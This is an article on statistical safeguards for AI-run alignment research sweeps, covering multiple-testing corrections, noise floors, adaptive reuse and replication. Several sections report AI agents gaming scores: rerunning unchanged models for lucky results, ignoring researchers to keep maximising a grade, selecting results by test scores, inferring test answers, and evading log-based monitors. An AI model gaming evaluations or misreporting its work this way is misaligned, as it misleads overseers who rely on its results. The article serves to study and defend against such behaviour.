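For most of Chen and colleagues' winning methods, a multiple-testing correction wouldn't change the conclusion that training helped, but the sycophancy result is less clear. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score of 26% is the geometric mean of three benchmarks, so it must have closed only about 8% of the gap on the third. If the untrained model scored 50% on that benchmark, the gain was about 4 points. On 200 items, that is less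 than one standard error of the difference between two models, so the gain could easily be luck even before correcting for multiple tests.

A correction also needs a rule for what counts as a test. In the three sweeps that each targeted a single jailbreak benchmark, agents proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453, of which 405 passed the checks on capability and refusals. The safe number to correct for is 453, because any scored method could have won by luck, including the 48 that later failed a check. Unscored proposals had no chance of winning, so they don't count.

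### Why not use 5×10⁻⁸?

The genetic threshold is Bonferroni's correction for about a million independent tests, which is far more than any of these sweeps ran. The sample a test needs for 80% power grows slowly with the number of tests:

| Methods tested | Bonferroni threshold | Sample needed, compared with one test at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.00033 | 2.5 times |
| 1,600 | 0.00003 | 3.2 times |
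| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 5 times |

A sweep of 150 methods that used the 5×10⁻⁸ significance threshold would need twice the sample that a correction for 150 tests requires, with no justification for the extra strictness.

The genome fixes the number of tests in a genome-wide association study, but in an AI-run sweep the number depends on the budget. If a method takes about an hour to train and score, five agents can test 240 methods in 48 hours, and fifty agents can test 2,400.

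The organisers of a sweep can solve this by setting a maximum number of submissions in advance and dividing 0.05 by that number. Setting the maximum too high only slightly increases the data needed. If they allow 240 methods and the agents submit only 150, the sweep needs about 6% more data than it would with a maximum of 150.

A limit on submissions doesn't stop an agent that analyses its own data from running many versions of an analysis and reporting only the best. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) tested agents on data with no real effect, and the agents reported p-values below 0.05 for nearly every analysis. The proposed remedy is to replay the agent many times to estimate how much its p-values need correcting. The median correction multiplied the reported p-value by 19, so a reported 0.01 would become 0.19. The estimates became more accurate with more replays, up to the 1,000 in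 the experiment.

Replaying an entire sweep 1,000 times would cost nearly $1 million, because five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $960 over 48 hours. That excludes spending on graphics processors. The August study avoided most of the need for replays by having a separate program score every method the same way. Replays would be more useful where agents choose their own analysis.

### How many of the kept changes are real?

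A web company uses its success rate to estimate how many of its wins are false. For AI-run research, a rough guide to this rate comes from autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Fortune (2026), his agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or about 3%.

If 3% of ideas work, and each gets a test with 80% power at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, then 1,000 ideas produce 24 real wins and about 24 false ones, a false positive risk of 50%. A threshold of 0.005 would reduce the risk to 9%, but keeping the power at 80% would require 1.7 times the sample.

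The true success rate may be lower than 3%, because some of the 20 changes may not be real improvements. At a threshold of 0.05, 700 useless changes would produce about 17 wins by chance, almost as many as the agent kept. But Karpathy's agent didn't use a significance test. According to O'Reilly, it kept a change if the score beat the current best and otherwise undid it. The number of false improvements this rule lets through depends on how noisy the scores are.

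Karpathy applied all 20 changes together to a larger model, and its training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an improvement of 11%. That is good evidence that some of the changes helped, but ten useful changes and ten useless ones could produce the same total. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, some gains from one session didn't replicate in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile".

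Finding the useless changes in such a group takes more work. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system for aerospace control problems that removes each of the agent's edits in turn and checks whether the result gets worse. It tries one training seed first and adds a second only if the first is inconclusive. One or two seeds are enough for large effects, but Karpathy's 20 changes contributed only about 0.5% each on average. If training time varies by 1% from run to run, detecting an effect of that size would take about 50 runs with the edit and 50 without it.

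The success rate also depends on how much room for improvement is left. A smaller autoresearch run that O'Reilly describes kept 9 of its 40 experiments (22%), and its biggest gain came from the fourth.

In alignment sweeps, the success rate depends on whether the claim being tested is that a method helps or that it beats the current leader. In Chen and colleagues' week-long sweeps, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten safety scores on the 32-billion-parameter model, and 141 of 227 did on the 72-billion-parameter one. If a third of methods truly reduce unsafe behaviour, the false positive risk for the claim that a method helps is only about 6%. New leaders were much rarer. The winner on the larger model appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. A small improvement on the leader late in a sweep is therefore much more likely to be noise.

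Calculating a success rate takes almost no extra work once a sweep has recorded all its scores. But the organisers have to define success before they see the scores, and they need a few retests to find out how many of the apparent successes are real.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much the score of an unchanged method varies from run to run. A sweep can measure it with its own A/A runs, by training one recipe several times with different seeds and scoring each model.

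Without such a check, a sweep that keeps every apparent improvement will keep many useless changes. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied public contests in which anyone, including an AI agent, can submit an improvement to a shared piece of work. They point out that if each version gets one noisy run, a change that does nothing beats the current version half the time. They tested this by training a small model with one variable renamed, which can't affect the result. The change was accepted 8 times out of 20.

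The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the noise from its test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran an identical training recipe with new seeds, which changed only the model's initial adapter weights and the order of the training data. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, and larger than differences the researchers had been reporting.

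Twenty repeat runs of one recipe would measure the noise floor to within about 16%. In a sweep of 150 methods, that adds 13% to the training cost. If the repeats have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the untrained model's score is known accurately, a method has to beat that score by 10.8 points to pass Bonferroni's correction for 150 tests. Repeat runs on the same benchmark can't detect the error from its choice of items, because every run gets the same ones. The organisers have to calculate that error separately, using the number of items.

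Some automated research systems already measure their noise floor. The aerospace system credits an improvement only if it exceeds the measured seed noise by a set margin. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that uses the standard deviation between runs, σ, to decide whether a new program replaces the current champion:

- if the gain is more than 2σ, accept it;
- if the gain is positive but no more than 2σ, run the program again with a new seed, and accept it only if both runs beat the champion;
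- otherwise, reject it.

This rule is better than keeping every apparent improvement, but it is still lenient. Suppose the champion's true score is known exactly and the new program is equally good. The new program has a 2% chance of beating the champion by more than 2σ. It has a 48% chance of a smaller gain, and half of those pass the second run, so the rule accepts a useless change 26% of the time. A system that tries hundreds of changes under this rule will accept many that do nothing.

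In the August study, some agents resubmitted unchanged models, hoping for a better score. Chen and colleagues found 26 cases, which they treated as cheating. One lucky rerun of a method that already worked reached the top three on its leaderboard. The organisers could schedule the reruns themselves and record the average score, so that reruns would measure the noise instead of letting agents exploit it.

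Repeat runs can also reveal a fault in the setup. In the 40-experiment run that O'Reilly describes, a code-formatting tool kept changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the file. The experiments still ran and gave plausible numbers, and the mistake wasted about four hours of computing. Rerunning the current best version every few hours would probably have exposed this, because its score would no longer have matched the recorded one.

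### A better test for lost capability

A method that makes a model safer may also make it less useful. On 200 prompts, the August study's capability filter catches only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. An ordinary significance test at 0.05 would catch a drop of 8 or 9 points, so it would have flagged the winning methods in the five sweeps where instruction-following fell most. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the score on maths problems by 10 points and still passed the filter.

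A method that lowers true accuracy from 70% to 60% would pass this filter about three times in four. This is a bigger problem in a sweep than in a single test, because the agents are searching for high scores and some methods gain safety by giving up usefulness. The search therefore favours methods whose loss of usefulness is just too small for the filter to detect.

The week-long sweep on the 32-billion-parameter model gives evidence of this. One check rejected submissions that were significantly more likely than the untrained model to refuse harmless requests, and 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed it. The highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap but failed this check. The winner closed 22% and passed with a refusal score right at the limit. The winner on the 72-billion-parameter model cleared its own limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

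Another check in those sweeps tested for a significant worsening in any of the ten safety scores. On the smaller model, the score for helping with harmful tasks got worse in 135 of the 340 submissions, but the check rejected only two submissions. In some of the 135, the worsening was probably noise, but the check could not identify which ones.

A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a set margin, would fix this, but it needs much more data. With a margin of 3 points and 200 prompts, a harmless method would pass only about 10% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model if the two models answered different prompts.

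Testing both models on the same prompts takes fewer prompts, because a harmless method leaves most answers unchanged. If 15% of the answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, about 1,300 prompts are enough. The general-knowledge benchmark in the August study has 14,042 questions, far more than needed. The instruction-following benchmark has only about 540 prompts, enough for a margin of about 5 points.

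A sweep could keep the lenient filter during the search, to remove models that have collapsed, and run the non-inferiority test only on a few finalists. The finalists should be tested on new prompts, because some of the 150 methods will have passed the filter by luck.

### Freezing descriptions before the results

Researchers who can change their account of an experiment after seeing the result can make a lucky score look like a confirmed prediction. The geneticists who retested the candidate genes for depression prevented this by registering their analysis plan in advance.

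The August study had a similar rule for the short papers that its agents wrote before training. The system locked each paper, and the same text appeared beside the score. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out details needed to reproduce it. An agent that changed its code needed approval again.

The agent's paper couldn't include a claimed outcome, so it made no prediction that the score could contradict. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an automated research system for four-legged robots that does record predictions. Each experiment changes only one aspect of an earlier set-up and has a permanent card with its prediction and result. If the predictions prove reliable, organisers could use them to estimate the success rates of different kinds of ideas and apply stricter thresholds to those unlikely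 to succeed. Web companies already apply stricter thresholds to metrics that a change is unlikely to move.

Freezing descriptions doesn't reduce the number of tests. A sweep with 150 frozen descriptions still has 150 chances to produce a false positive, so it needs the same correction.

### A public log of every test

No multiple-testing correction works if some of the tests are left out, and automated systems can make this problem worse if they choose what to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both were given an invented classification task, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose which experiments to report using a score that included test results.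 They favoured experiments that did well on the test even when the training or validation results were weak.

A reader of the finished paper would struggle to notice such problems. Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor to look for them. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require both the logs and the code.

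Few automated research systems publish enough for this kind of audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 of them and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Two thirds disclose how they selected their results, though this figure is approximate because a second reader who checked ten systems from their abstracts agreed with the first on only 60% of these judgements.

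Chen and colleagues do better than most by plotting the score of every method, including those that failed the capability filter. But their paper gives inconsistent totals for the number of methods. A numbered public log would also show how many there were.

A useful log would record each submission before its score arrives, and would keep crashes, rejected methods and reruns. Storing the log is cheap, but publishing it carries risks. Later agents may train on it, which could spoil the benchmarks, and descriptions of how to bypass a model's safeguards may help attackers. Organisers could delay publication or let outside auditors see the sensitive parts.

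### Building the rules into the software

An agent can ignore an instruction to count its tests, but it can't skip a step that the software performs automatically. Sargsyan's software counts every test against a LORD error budget and keeps the threshold and the p-value calculation out of the agent's code.

For each hypothesis, the software generates a fixed testing program with gaps for the agent's code. The agent receives only the exploration data. Once the agent finishes, the program compares the result with the baseline on separate validation data and calculates the p-value with a fixed test. Each hypothesis gets its own validation data, so the p-values stay independent, as LORD requires.

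Sargsyan also built a sandbox in which the validation files don't exist while the agent's code is running. Code given a file's exact location still couldn't read it. The sandbox doesn't protect public benchmarks that an agent can get elsewhere, and the main software doesn't use it yet.

The main obstacle in an alignment sweep would be getting separate validation data. Testing each of 150 methods on 200 new items would take 30,000 items per benchmark, while the benchmarks in the August study had about 200 on average. Writing 30,000 good test items for deception or power seeking would be slow, and generating them with another model could introduce errors that all the methods share.

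*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a related task, in which one AI system looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. For example, the system might test whether an image model asked for a cat in a kitchen draws an orange one at least 40% of the time. Without error control, 40% to 95% of the patterns that existing AI methods reported were false.

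Their first remedy is to split the budget in half. The AI system uses one half to search for patterns, and a statistical test uses the other half to check each candidate on new outputs. The test turns each p-value into an e-value, which, like the ratio in the mSPRT, averages 1 or less if the null hypothesis is true. One conversion formula is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50. Multiplying the e-values from several batches of new outputs combines their evidence.

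A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then ranks the e-values from largest to smallest. For K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, it finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), and accepts the top k hypotheses. With 150 hypotheses and a target of 10%, accepting ten patterns requires each to have an e-value of at least 150. A single p-value would have to be about 0.00001 to reach that, whereas three batches with p-values of 0.008 each would be enough.

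Unlike LORD's standard guarantee, this one holds however the tests depend on each other, which suits AI-run sweeps because their methods share code and test items. In the experiments, the procedure lowered the FDR to about the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on the same budget.

Part of the loss comes from having to choose K in advance. If the researchers allow for 500 hypotheses and the system tests only 150, every e-value must be 3.3 times larger than necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested, but in return it restricts the search in two ways. The part of the system that chooses the next test receives only a rough grade for the evidence so far, and the system must stop testing a hypothesis once its evidence is strong enough or it has had a set number of rounds. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods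 with the same guarantee.

DISCO would need changes before it could run an alignment sweep. It assumes that the model under study stays the same and that getting a new output from it takes little compute, whereas a sweep has to train a new model for each method. But the week-long sweeps scored their models with simulated conversations instead of a fixed list of questions, so new conversations could supply new evidence about each trained model. The August agents also saw exact scores after every attempt. To use a rule like DISCO's, the organisers would have to show them coarser scores, such as grades from one to five, and the agents would probably improve their methods more slowly.

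## What changes when each experiment is chosen in light of earlier scores?

Geneticists fix their list of variants before anyone sees the data, and A/B testers try each change on new visitors. In an AI-run sweep, the agents see how earlier methods scored, design new ones in response and test them on the same benchmark, a practice called adaptive reuse. Chen and colleagues let all five agents see every earlier score, so a method late in a sweep could depend on more than a hundred scores, all from the same few hundred questions.

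### Why Bonferroni's guarantee fails

Bonferroni's correction holds even when tests are correlated, but it assumes that each useless method has at most a 0.05/150 chance of passing in a sweep of 150. This assumption holds if the method doesn't depend on the benchmark's questions. If an agent uses earlier scores on those questions to build a method, a useless method can have a much higher chance of passing.

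Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes/no questions, and an agent submits 149 models that answer independently and at random. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The agent keeps the 70 or so models that scored above 50% and builds a 150th model, which answers each question by their majority vote.

The models in the vote got just under 52% of these 500 questions right on average. Voting adds up their small leads over chance, so the combined model scores about 62%, even though the agent saw only total scores and never a question. Bonferroni's correction for 150 tests requires 58%, so the combined model nearly always passes, although it would score 50% on new questions. The correction should have kept the chance of any such false win to 2.5%.

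Agents are unlikely to build exactly this model, but they do build on whatever scored well. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found agents that trained a model with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring version and used it to train the next generation. Any luck in the first score then carried over into later models.

A correction can still work if it counts every method the agent could have tested. Suppose an agent submits one method per round and learns only whether the organisers accepted it. It has one possible method in round 1, two in round 2 (one for each answer), four in round 3, and 1,023 in total over ten rounds. The benchmark's questions affect which of these methods the agent submits, but not which methods are possible. The 1,023 methods are therefore fixed before the data arrive, like a geneticist's list, and dividing 0.05 by 1,023 restores the guarantee. This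 requires about 1.8 times as much data as correcting for ten tests.

If the agent sees exact scores on a 200-question benchmark, each round has 201 possible outcomes instead of two. After ten rounds there are more than 10²⁰ possible methods. Correcting for them all takes more than eight times the data, and the amount needed grows with every round.

### Dividing the error budget over every possible history

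Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use this kind of counting in a procedure called REUSE, designed for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Each round works as follows:

1. An agent proposes up to K changes to the current system. It can use separate development data as much as it likes.
2. A program compares each changed system with the current one on a fixed set of evaluation items.
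3. If any change passes a statistical test, the best of those that pass replaces the current system. This is a promotion.
4. The agent learns which change won promotion, if any, and sees no scores.

The threshold depends on the round, t, and on the number of earlier promotions, p. Each comparison gets an error budget of

δ(t, p) = α × w(t) × v(p) / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

Here α is the total allowance, usually 0.05, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, and each leads to K new comparisons. The weight w(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)) divides the allowance between rounds, so it is 1/2 in round 1, 1/6 in round 2 and 1/12 in round 3. The weight v(p) divides the allowance between promotion counts and runs through the same values, starting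 at 1/2 for no promotions. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the budgets for all possible comparisons add up to at most α.

Take round 3 after one promotion, with eight candidates per round:

- The weights are 1/12 and 1/6, which leaves 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, for this situation.
- The promotion came in round 1 or round 2 and went to one of eight candidates, so there are 16 possible histories.
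- Each history leads to eight comparisons, or 128 in all, and each gets 0.0007/128, or about 0.0000054.

REUSE uses half of this for the promotion test and half for estimating a minimum size for the gain. The promotion test uses only items where one system succeeds and the other fails. If the change is useless, the changed system wins each of these items with probability at most one half. If the two systems differ on 100 of 2,000 items, the changed system has to win at least 73 of those 100, while an ordinary one-sided test at 0.05 would require only 59.

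In return for its strict threshold, REUSE gives at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement. This holds only if the evaluation items are used for nothing else in the search and the agent learns nothing about them except the promotion decisions. Part of the strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of threshold rules, an agent that sees only these decisions can eventually force a false promotion unless the threshold rises about as fast as it does in REUSE.

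### Seventy-five false promotions and almost the same gain

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task far from alignment, predicting forest type from data such as elevation and soil. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed changes to the settings of a conventional classifier. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. For each rule, they did 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 with 10,000. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples and called a promotion false if its gain there was zero or less.

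| Rule | Promotions per run (2,000 items) | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, points | False promotions in 30 runs (10,000 items) | True gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Test each change at 0.05 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 items, about 19% of the best-score rule's promotions were false. Bonferroni made no false promotions but missed most of the available gain. REUSE also avoided false promotions, and it gained as much as the best-score rule.

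Much of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni probably comes from how it screened candidates. It first compared them on 20,000 development examples, and used the evaluation items only about four times per run, when a candidate already had a clear lead. Each promotion was therefore worth about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the best-score rule, and larger gains are easier to detect. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested a candidate on the evaluation items in every round. It made fewer promotions per run than Bonferroni, with 1.0 against 1.3 on 2,000 items and 3.3 against 6.5 on 10,000 items. Bonferroni with the same screening on development examples might have done about as well as REUSE.

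The experiment also gives little sign that adaptive reuse caused errors that Bonferroni couldn't prevent. The agent saw exact scores in the Bonferroni runs, which breaks the correction's assumptions, but it still made no false promotions. A small model choosing among standard classifier settings has little room to exploit the evaluation items. The guarantee would matter more with a stronger agent that writes its own code.

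### When does a false promotion matter?

The best-score rule made 75 false promotions and ended up 0.02 points ahead of REUSE, a difference well within the noise. Its worst promotion lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, but it promoted about four real improvements for every false one, and their gains easily made up for the losses. In another set of runs, with a much weaker screen, the REUSE test rejected all nine useless or harmful candidates that reached it. When Sun and colleagues removed the test, there were six false promotions, but the final accuracy was about the same.

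If the only product is a final system and a bad change does little harm, preventing false promotions has little value. eBay's analysts used the same reasoning to reach a threshold of 0.45 for a single test.

False promotions matter more when people want to know which changes work. A researcher who treated the best-score rule's promotions as a list of discoveries would be wrong about one in five. False promotions also matter more when a change does harm that the score doesn't measure. An alignment method promoted by chance may have made the model worse at following instructions, and a lenient capability filter might not catch it.

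Methods can also accumulate useless changes. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of every method, and the ratings rose over the sweep for all ten alignment failures. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a sweep, the link weakened or reversed. Agents adding parts that do nothing would produce this pattern, though the remaining problems may also have needed more complicated solutions. In the weak-to-strong study, complexity levelled off while scores kept rising. Wen and colleagues also report that their agents usually tested which parts of a method mattered and had already removed most of the useless ones.

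### How much does ordinary search overfit?

Overfitting here means finding a method that suits the particular evaluation items better than it suits the task. Adaptive search can overfit badly in theory, but in practice it often overfits very little. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, point out that people have reused popular machine-learning benchmarks for years, and that improvements on the old test sets have mostly carried over to new ones. They suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. A short description can't include details about thousands of individual test items, so a method that can be described that briefly can't have overfitted much.

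They tested this with agents running on Claude Opus, which searched for good models on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting human preferences. In one experiment, another agent compressed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from that description and the training data, without seeing the first agent's code or any validation scores. The rebuilt models matched the originals to within 5% at 38 of 41 points where the original search had found an improvement. With an empty description, the fresh agent did only as well as the first agent's first attempt.

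In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues limited the searching agent's feedback with a version of the ladder mechanism, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. The original releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. In the new version, the agent learns only whether its submission beat the best so far. Agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as agents with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks.

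The one-bit ladder also gives a guarantee, because it limits the number of possible histories. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so seven improvements among 50 submissions can occur in C(49, 6) ways, or roughly 14 million. Correcting for all of them gives an error margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 items, compared with 2.4 points for the first improvement. The gaps between validation and fresh data were much smaller, at 0.0 to 1.9 points on the five tasks where the guarantee applied.

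This is good evidence that an agent told to try a range of approaches will overfit little when it has thousands of evaluation items, but weaker evidence about alignment sweeps, whose benchmarks are much smaller. On 200 items, the same margins would be about 12 and 23 points, too wide to rule out serious overfitting. One-bit feedback also works best when methods differ a lot. Late in a sweep, when two good methods differ by a point or two, the bit mostly reflects noise.

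The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and let them read the validation examples. For several tasks, the team also made the validation sets smaller or noisier. Validation results were more than 10% better than results on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. None of these 38 gains could be reproduced from a 128-token description. The same was true at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so failure to reproduce is a useful warning sign but not proof of overfitting.

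The August study's agents couldn't read the test items, so this result shows what happens if that protection fails, not what agents can do with scores alone.

A small evaluation set can cause trouble even when an agent follows the rules. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, gave a coding agent about 200 experiments to find a better way of combining professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent's score came from only 65 quarters of data. Shin ran the search three times and then tested the winning methods on 36 later quarters:

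| | Error on the search data | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of forecasts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

(Errors are relative to the simple average for the same period.)

All three methods beat the simple average on the search data but did worse on the later data, where run 3 fell behind the simple average. Some of the loss may come from changes in the economy, since the later period includes the pandemic, but run 3 also did worse when Shin left out 2020. According to the experiment log, most of run 3's apparent gain came from one added component, which made its later forecasts worse. With 36 quarters, none of the differences on the later data was statistically significant.

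### Rerunning for luck

An agent can benefit from noise by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Some researchers call this lottery-farming.

After each sweep in the August study, a monitor read the agents' full logs, including their reasoning, and another AI reviewed anything suspicious. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods this way, including the 26 unchanged reruns. One agent described its score as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the submission was rational. The other flagged cases were attempts to get around the rules, and none reached the top three of a leaderboard.

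The agent's reasoning was correct, given how the leaderboard worked. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten identical submissions will be about 4.6 points too high on average, and the agent loses only time when a submission scores low. The 26 cases may also be an undercount. The monitor relied heavily on what the agents wrote down, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

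The sweeps at Arcadia Impact had more of this behaviour. In one, agents were graded on a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have taken hold among AI safety researchers. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because all the agents had settled on resubmitting the same text to exploit the noisy grades. The researchers asked for real research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with a different Claude model and a longer time limit had the same result.

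One agent in that task restarted with an empty memory and began collecting data from a web forum, as the researchers wanted. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score. Competition between agents may encourage reruns, though one episode isn't enough to establish that.

Reruns were harder to notice in a sweep that seemed to go well. Agents had to teach a model sets of invented associations, and the score rose steadily. The researcher in charge thought all of the agents had stayed focused. Arcadia Impact also uses check-ins, in which researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through and ask the copy what it is trying to do. The check-ins showed that one agent had decided the evaluation was "noise-dominated" and had spent more than ten submissions in a row on near-copies of one method. An agent could lie in a check-in, so check-ins can't rule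 out problems.

In a third sweep, agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that further training wouldn't remove it. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately, a fault that turned out to be useful. Since they couldn't score any higher, the agents designed harder tests of their own and used them to find better methods. The researchers rated this the most successful of the three sweeps, and much the same happened when they ran it again.

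### Reruns and early stopping

Rerunning a method until it scores well resembles stopping an A/B test as soon as it shows a winner, because both use chance variation to decide when to stop. But someone who checks an A/B test every day keeps all the earlier data, while an agent that reruns a method starts from nothing and discards the low scores. Fourteen independent reruns would therefore raise the false positive rate to 51%, compared with 22% for fourteen daily checks.

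Scores from reruns on the same benchmark aren't fully independent, which limits how much an agent can inflate its best score by trying again. Resubmitting a trained model changes only its sampled answers and their grades. If the questions happen to suit the model, they suit it every time, so this part of the error doesn't grow with the number of attempts. Retraining the model with a new seed gives the agent more variation to exploit.

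Web companies can correct for early stopping with statistics that remain valid however often they check the results, because those methods use all the data. The equivalent for a sweep is to use every score a method has received.

### Can organisers stop it?

Averaging removes most of the advantage of rerunning a method. If the leaderboard shows the mean of a method's scores and the organisers set the number of runs in advance, the mean has no upward bias. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 3 points, its standard error is about 1 point. If the agent decides when to stop, a small bias remains. For example, if it runs a method a second time only when the first score is below the method's true average, the recorded mean will be about 0.6 points too high on average, compared with 1.7 points if the leaderboard keeps the better of two scores.

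Averaging works only if the scoring program can detect a rerun. Identical model files are easy to match, but the agent at Arcadia Impact submitted near-copies, which this matching would count as new methods. The program could instead compare the models' answers and treat two models that agree on almost every question as the same method, though this would sometimes merge two different methods.

Counting submissions centrally is simpler. The scoring program already handles every submission, so it can include reruns in the total used for Bonferroni's correction. This is enough when agents rerun an unchanged method, because its design doesn't depend on the new scores. If agents add 50 reruns to a sweep of 150 methods, keeping the same power takes about 3% more data. A central count does not fix adaptive reuse, because the voting model in the earlier example was only one of 150 submissions and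 still passed.

Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed this kind of behaviour only when the cap was as tight as about 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks again.

Limiting feedback deals with both problems. An agent that learns only whether a method was accepted has much less information to build on, and under REUSE, an unchanged method has almost no chance of beating its earlier score by enough to pass. In the weak-to-strong study, agents used exact scores to work out the correct answers to some individual test items.

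The drawback is that small benchmarks can then confirm only large improvements. Suppose REUSE runs on 200 questions with one screened candidate per test, and the new and current models differ on 60 of them. To pass the first test, the new model must win 41 of those 60, a lead of 11 percentage points. By the fourth test, after two promotions, it must win 46, a lead of 16 points. Many of the August study's winning methods beat the untrained model by more than 16 points, so REUSE could have confirmed that they helped. It would have rejected most of the small improvements that agents made on one another's methods late in a sweep, even when those improvements were real.

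## What would count as an independent replication of an alignment result?

A replication can expose an error only if it is unlikely to repeat that error. In genetics, a new cohort provides an independent check on chance differences in who was recruited, but not on population stratification if both teams recruit in the same regions.

A method from an AI-run sweep can look good for several wrong reasons. Suppose a method raises a model's score on an honesty benchmark by 20 points, but only 6 of them reflect a real gain in honesty. Another 2 points come from a lucky training seed and 3 from questions that happen to suit the method. The model has also learned to recognise the benchmark's format, which adds 4 points, and the judge marks evasive answers as honest, which adds 5. The result of a retest depends on what the researchers change:

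| What changes | Expected gain | Error it tests | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 18 | luck in one training run | questions, format, judge |
| Questions, from the same benchmark | 17 | a method that suits particular questions, including through adaptive reuse | seed, format, judge |
| Benchmark, with the same judge | 13 | the questions and format of one benchmark | seed, judge, flaws that the benchmarks share |
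| Judge | 15 | one judge's mistakes | seed, questions, format, mistakes that judges share |
| Model family | varies | dependence on one model's weaknesses | questions, format, judge |
| Production training | varies | whether the gain survives a larger model and other training | questions, format, judge |

If the researchers reran the experiment with ten new seeds, they would get about 18 points nearly every time. This agreement would look more convincing than it should, because every run would share the same benchmark and judge errors. They would get close to 6 points only by changing the seed, the benchmark and the judge together.

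### What the August study checked

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the hill-climbing benchmarks, because a fix for a model that lies under pressure may do nothing for a model that lies when told to. Each held-out benchmark also had to use new scenarios, a new subject or a new task format. The held-out benchmark for prompt injection, for example, tested models that were using tools, which the hill-climbing benchmarks did not.

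The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten alignment failures. If the methods had no effect outside the hill-climbing benchmarks, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The result is good evidence that the training usually changed more than the scores the agents were optimizing. It is weaker evidence about any single failure, because beating the untrained model shows only that the effect was in the right direction, and geneticists also want a replication to find an effect of similar size.

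Two of the held-out checks were closer to new questions than to new benchmarks, because the agents were optimising on other parts of the same benchmarks. For power seeking, the team held out some of a benchmark's text-adventure games. For privacy, it held out a benchmark's section on European data protection law.

The team chose a method to study further by taking the leading methods on each leaderboard and keeping the one with the best held-out score. A lucky held-out score therefore helped a method get chosen, which is why Chen and colleagues call the held-out benchmark a validation set. If three methods are equally good and the benchmark has 200 questions, the highest-scoring of the three will score about 3 points too high on average. The ten-out-of-ten result avoids this bias because it uses the method that led the leaderboard, whatever its held-out score.

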